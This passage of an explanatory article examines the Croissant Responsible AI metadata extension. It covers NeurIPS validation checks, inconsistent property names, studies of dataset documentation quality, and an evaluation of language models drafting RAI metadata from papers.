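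They tested Croissant Baker on more than 140 datasets, including a hospital database with 886 million rows. For 25 datasets from the NeurIPS 2025 track, it produced 24 valid files and agreed with the authors' own Croissant files on 97.9% of the column types compared. The authors' files may contain mistakes too, so a match doesn't guarantee that a column type is correct. Users have to supply the RAI text themselves, because a program can read column types from a file, but the file may not record how the creators recruited annotators or which patients they left out.

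In earlier releases of the tool, if a user entered "false" in quotation marks for synthetic data, the software read it as text and treated any text as true. The resulting file therefore listed the dataset as containing synthetic data when the user had said it did not. The current release stops with an error instead, according to MIT.

Once the file is ready, authors run it through the validator, which makes four checks according to NeurIPS:

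1. The file is valid JSON.
2. It follows the Croissant schema, meaning the rules for how its parts fit together.
3. It contains all the required RAI entries.
4. Software can load records from the dataset within a reasonable time.

An earlier version of the validator did not check for RAI metadata, as a surviving copy from NeurIPS shows. The current version tests only whether the entries are present, so CouncilMail's file would pass even if the annotators had checked only a tenth of the topics.

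Authors may also use an entry to point to a section of their paper when Croissant can't hold the full answer, for example because it contains equations. Such an entry would presumably pass the check for presence, but anyone with only the metadata file would have to find the paper to get the full answer.

Authors then submit the file and the dataset's address through OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews. Reviewers receive an automated report on whether the address works and the metadata is present. NeurIPS told them that the report doesn't replace their own judgement and asked them to check that the authors had adequately documented limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. It also banned them from using language models for any part of the review.

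A careful reviewer can compare the metadata with the paper and look through some of the data. That could expose a bias statement that belongs to another dataset, but not an exaggerated account of how carefully people checked the labels. In the 2025 survey, 11% of reviewers said they hadn't inspected the data directly and had relied on the paper.

### Names that don't match

Checking whether a property is present only works if everyone uses the same name for it. In JSON-LD, changing one letter of a name, or just its capitalization, makes it a different property. NeurIPS, MLCommons and tool developers don't always agree on the names.

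`rai:hasSyntheticData` is the most awkward case because NeurIPS requires it but MLCommons doesn't define it in version 1.0. Croissant Baker now writes the entry as `cb:hasSyntheticData`, using its own prefix, to keep `rai:` for names in the official vocabulary. Its command for adding RAI metadata to an existing file also changes the `rai:` name to the `cb:` one. Running that command on a finished NeurIPS file would make the file more faithful to the extension, but the entry would no longer have the name that NeurIPS requires.

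The usual Python library for Croissant files, mlcroissant, spells two official properties differently from version 1.0. It writes `rai:dataCollectionTimeFrame`, with a capital F, instead of `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe`, and `rai:dataDataManipulationProtocol` instead of `rai:dataManipulationProtocol`. Neither property is in the NeurIPS minimum, so these spellings shouldn't cause a submission to fail. But the earlier 2026 guidelines referred authors to a Python tutorial and included instructions to fill in both, so some of the resulting files probably contain the wrong property names.

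An undated table in the MLCommons documentation gives further variant names, including `rai:dataSensitive` for personal and sensitive information and the singular `rai:dataLimitation`. Both correspond to entries that NeurIPS requires, so an author who copied these names could write full answers and still appear to have omitted the required entries.

The provenance entries have a smaller mismatch. MLCommons' examples name activities and agents with `prov:label`, as the CouncilMail fragment does, but PROV-O uses `rdfs:label`, from an older web standard. General provenance software may therefore follow the links but show the steps without their names.

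## Whether the properties get filled in, and how well

The adoption figures for Croissant count files regardless of their contents. Akhtar and colleagues reported about 400,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in 2024, and MLCommons put the number at 700,000 in February 2026. But Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CroissantMiner* that a platform generating such a file can infer only structural details such as column names and types. These totals, like the Open Data Institute's for Hugging Face, therefore don't measure RAI documentation.

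Nobody seems to have published a count of files that contain `rai:` properties, though the NeurIPS organisers remarked that few submissions in 2025 had any RAI documentation. A count looks feasible, since the track required Croissant files that year and, according to Al Attrach and colleagues, 85.5% of its 497 accepted papers gave a public address for their data. Files from 2026 would be a poorer guide to what people do voluntarily, because NeurIPS required RAI metadata in all dataset submissions that year.

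The remaining evidence comes from studies of other kinds of documentation, mostly for datasets older than the extension. These studies at least show which topics creators cover when they are fairly free to choose.

### What creators wrote before the extension

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. The site offers a dataset card template, but only 30.9% of the datasets had a non-empty card. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

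One of the template's five sections, "Considerations for Using the Data", covers social impact, biases and other limitations, which correspond closely to three of the RAI properties. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% of the cards had some content in all five sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets with no downloads. But the considerations section made up only 2.1% of the text in those top 100 cards, while the description and structure of the data took up about 70%. A validator that checks only whether an entry is present would pass most of these cards.

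The discussion in Yang and colleagues' own paper and a passage in *CroissantMiner* both describe the 2.1% as the share of cards that have the section, which can't be right if at least 86 of the top 100 have it.

Length is a crude measure of quality, since a short statement about bias can be a good one. Yang and colleagues therefore also had five people rate 150 randomly chosen cards. Explanations of preprocessing averaged 1.21 out of 5, and even general descriptions, which scored highest, averaged only 2.92.

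Papers in the NeurIPS track did better than those in data journals, which publish papers describing datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares the journals with 232 dataset papers that the track published from 2021 to 2023. Limits on how far the data generalises were mentioned in 65% of the NeurIPS papers and 8% of the journal papers, and social concerns in 58% of the NeurIPS papers and 12% of the journal papers. The track encouraged authors to attach documentation, which may explain part of the gap, but the two groups of papers also cover different kinds of data.

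The NeurIPS papers look weaker against a fixed standard. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed 60 datasets from the same three years on 18 criteria based on the practice of librarians and archivists. They used the first 30 datasets to develop the criteria, so their main results come from the other 30, each scored by two reviewers. The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. All 30 explained their purpose adequately, and 93% of the assessments gave a pass for collection, processing and labelling.

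No dataset met the minimum standard on two criteria, a statement of how the authors' backgrounds might have shaped the data and a measurement of the environmental impact of making it. Many researchers wouldn't expect to supply either, so these zeros partly reflect the choice of criteria. The results on ethics are harder to dismiss. Fewer than 20% of the papers earned even partial credit above the minimum standard for discussing ethical questions, because most included only what the conference checklists required.

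NeurIPS tightened its requirements for datasets over those years, but Bhardwaj and colleagues found no improvement. The median dataset passed 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, and the share with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. The sample was only about ten datasets per year, so the decline could be due to chance. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), which scores another 100 papers submitted to the track, partly blames conferences for having no standard, quantifiable criteria for data quality.

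### What a form can get people to supply

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets from each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository) for a list of items, most of which came from datasheets. Very few pages included more than half of the items that applied to the dataset. The paper first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, so it too is evidence about practice before the extension.

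The repository's metadata form made a large difference to what was documented. Every Kaggle and OpenML page in the sample had statistics about the data, and no Hugging Face page did. For links to papers or systems that used the dataset, UC Irvine scored 100% and Hugging Face 92%, while Kaggle and OpenML scored zero. In each case, the high-scoring repositories had a place for the information in their metadata. This is encouraging for the RAI extension, which provides a place for each of its topics.

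However, a platform can calculate statistics and a creator can look up a link, while questions that call for judgement went mostly unanswered. Of the 100 datasets, 95 came with a description of tasks the data had already been used for and 62 with recommended uses, but only two with uses to avoid. None had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people it describes, not even the 25 from Hugging Face, whose template has a section on social impact. The comparison is imperfect because the item scored is narrower than that section and only four of the Hugging Face datasets were about people. Still, it suggests that a template section works better for collecting information that already exists than for getting answers to questions nobody has thought about.

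### The 2024 user study

Akhtar and colleagues began testing the vocabulary itself in April 2024, a month after its release. They recruited nine volunteers from the Croissant development community, with backgrounds in subjects such as dataset documentation and responsible AI. The volunteers described ten well-known datasets, including the image collection CIFAR-10 and MMLU, a set of exam questions for testing language models. Three people described each dataset, which gave thirty descriptions. They had not made the datasets, and worked from each one's data, paper and Hugging Face card.

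Each description covered ten core properties and six from the RAI extension: the collection process, its timeframe, the annotation platform, the annotators' demographics, the use cases, and personal or sensitive information. The study left out biases, limitations and social impact, three of the five RAI properties that NeurIPS later chose from version 1.0 as its minimum.

To see whether the three people gave similar answers, Akhtar and colleagues used BLEU, a score designed for judging machine translation. BLEU measures how much two texts overlap in sequences of up to four words, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.55 for the core properties (the published scores cover eight of the ten) and 0.41 for the RAI properties.

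BLEU compares wording and ignores meaning. If one annotator writes "crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk" and another writes "MTurk staff", they agree about the platform but get a low score because they have no words in common. Something similar happened in the study with MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. Agreement on its licence was only 0.34 because one annotator pasted in the text of the licence instead of its name. Two long sentences that differ only in the word "not" would get a high score.

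The gap between 0.55 and 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that people disagree more about responsible AI. Core properties such as the language have short answers that are easy to find on the dataset's page, whereas most RAI properties take prose, and the annotators had to search the paper for it. The scores for individual core and RAI properties also overlap. The lowest average was for a core property, the publisher, at 0.26, which annotators commonly confused with the creator. Among the RAI properties, the collection timeframe, which takes dates, averaged 0.63, while annotator demographics averaged 0.29.

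Some of the disagreement was probably real, though, since agreement was lower where annotators were less confident of their answers. For seven of the thirty descriptions, they also reported that some properties were redundant or impossible to fill in. The problems were with RAI properties such as demographics and sensitive information, for which the answers were either missing from the dataset's documentation or hard to find there.

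The volunteers thought that Croissant captured the important information for 25 of the 30 descriptions, and about 90% of the responses rated the specification as understandable. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that people from the Croissant community already knew the format to some extent. The study also had no reference answers, so three annotators could all give the same answer and be wrong.

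### Extracting the properties from papers

Arda and colleagues created reference answers to test whether language models can fill in Croissant metadata from a dataset's paper. They collected 602 papers, mostly about popular datasets on Hugging Face, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 30 properties for each, ten core ones and all twenty from the RAI extension. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers checked the drafts against the text, with at least three people judging each value. The volunteers judged the draft fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. Among the rest, the most common fault was an incomplete answer (43%), followed by information under the wrong property (19.5%), while invented content made up 9.7%.

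The researchers used 88 of the checked papers as a test set for other models. Each model read a whole paper and produced a record, and a separate model, GLM-5, compared the RAI answers with the reference. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. An answer scored 0 if the model left out something the paper documented or filled in something the paper didn't document. Correct blanks didn't affect the score.

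Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest overall, at 0.71, with 0.75 on the core properties and 0.69 on the RAI properties. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the RAI properties, at 0.71. The table shows Sonnet 4.6's results for nine of the twenty properties, alongside the share of the 102 checked papers that documented each one.

| Property | Papers that document it | Score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
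| `rai:dataUseCases` | 100% | 0.98 |
| `rai:dataLimitations` | 95% | 0.87 |
| `rai:dataBiases` | 74% | 0.66 |
| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | 66% | 0.70 |
| `rai:annotationsPerItem` | 57% | 0.55 |
| `rai:annotatorDemographics` | 43% | 0.73 |
| `rai:dataAnnotationPlatform` | 34% | 0.69 |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | 30% | 0.53 |
| `rai:dataCollectionMissingData` | 13% | 0.25 |

The middle column shows what authors wrote in their papers, which may be much more than they put in any metadata file. The scores include half marks, so 0.66 for biases doesn't mean that 66% of the answers were correct. The score for missing data is unreliable because only 11 of the test papers documented it.

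The scores also depend on GLM-5. In a check on 200 answers, many of them deliberately difficult, it matched the human verdict 71.5% of the time, almost as often as two human raters matched each other. When it differed, it was usually too lenient, so the true scores may be somewhat lower. Stronger models have come out since, though, and would probably do better.

Dividing the work into steps made the results worse. Arda and colleagues built four systems that split the task among several model calls or let the model search for passages. With Sonnet 4.6, these systems left blank 11% to 15% of the RAI properties for which the papers contained answers, compared with 2.4% when the model read the whole paper and answered everything at once. For MMLU, one system recorded that graduate and undergraduate students had collected the questions, but it put this under the collection and annotation properties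 and left `rai:annotatorDemographics` empty.

The vocabulary is part of the difficulty. Among the RAI properties, the human checkers agreed least about `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` and `rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol`. Their disagreement about the second is unsurprising because MLCommons' own examples use it inconsistently. Arda and colleagues recommend more precise definitions, which would help people as well as models.

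### Automation and reflection

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to reflect as they wrote them. Arda and colleagues are more concerned with volume, since Hugging Face users created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025, too many to document by hand. They propose that the system draft the metadata and the dataset's creators review it, concentrating on the properties where the system is weakest. Two of the paper's co-authors, Mubashara Akhtar and Joan Giner-Miguelez, are also core contributors to the RAI extension.

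There is a good case for extracting the properties from papers when a dataset already exists. Its creators can no longer change how they collected the data, and many won't return to fill in a new form. Most of the papers checked discuss biases and nearly all discuss limitations, but someone with only the platform's Croissant file would see none of this. Reading a paper with Sonnet 4.6 costs about 13 cents.

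For a new dataset, extraction comes too late to prompt the early reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted, because the creators have already chosen their sources and hired their annotators by the time a paper exists. A model also can't extract what the creators never considered. If a team didn't ask whether the people in its photographs had agreed to appear, the paper would contain nothing about it, and the correct output would be a blank.

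A blank could still be useful, since it would show a dataset's creators which question they hadn't answered. But the models tended to write something even where the paper had no information. Arda and colleagues are especially worried about this for biases, social impact and sensitive information, where a plausible guess would misrepresent what the creators had said. They want creators to explicitly approve any property on which the human checkers often disagreed.

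A check in the same paper gives some reason to doubt that authors would catch the guesses. The researchers repeated the annotation of ten papers, this time showing the volunteers drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet 4.5. Against the new reference answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.67 to 0.93 and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.82 to 0.63. The papers were the same, so the volunteers seem to have accepted much of whichever draft they saw. Ten papers is a small sample, however. A dataset's creators also know more than a volunteer and should notice more mistakes, but they may be rushing to meet a submission deadline.

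No study here compared creators who wrote their own documentation with creators who corrected a draft, so none of this proves that creators reflect more when they write the answers themselves. The Hugging Face cards also suggest that many people without a draft write very little about impact and bias. Al Attrach and colleagues take a middle position for their own tool, letting an AI agent propose text but requiring a person to review it. A stricter version would let a model extract facts such as the dates and the annotation platform, but ask the creators about biases and social impact before showing them a draft.
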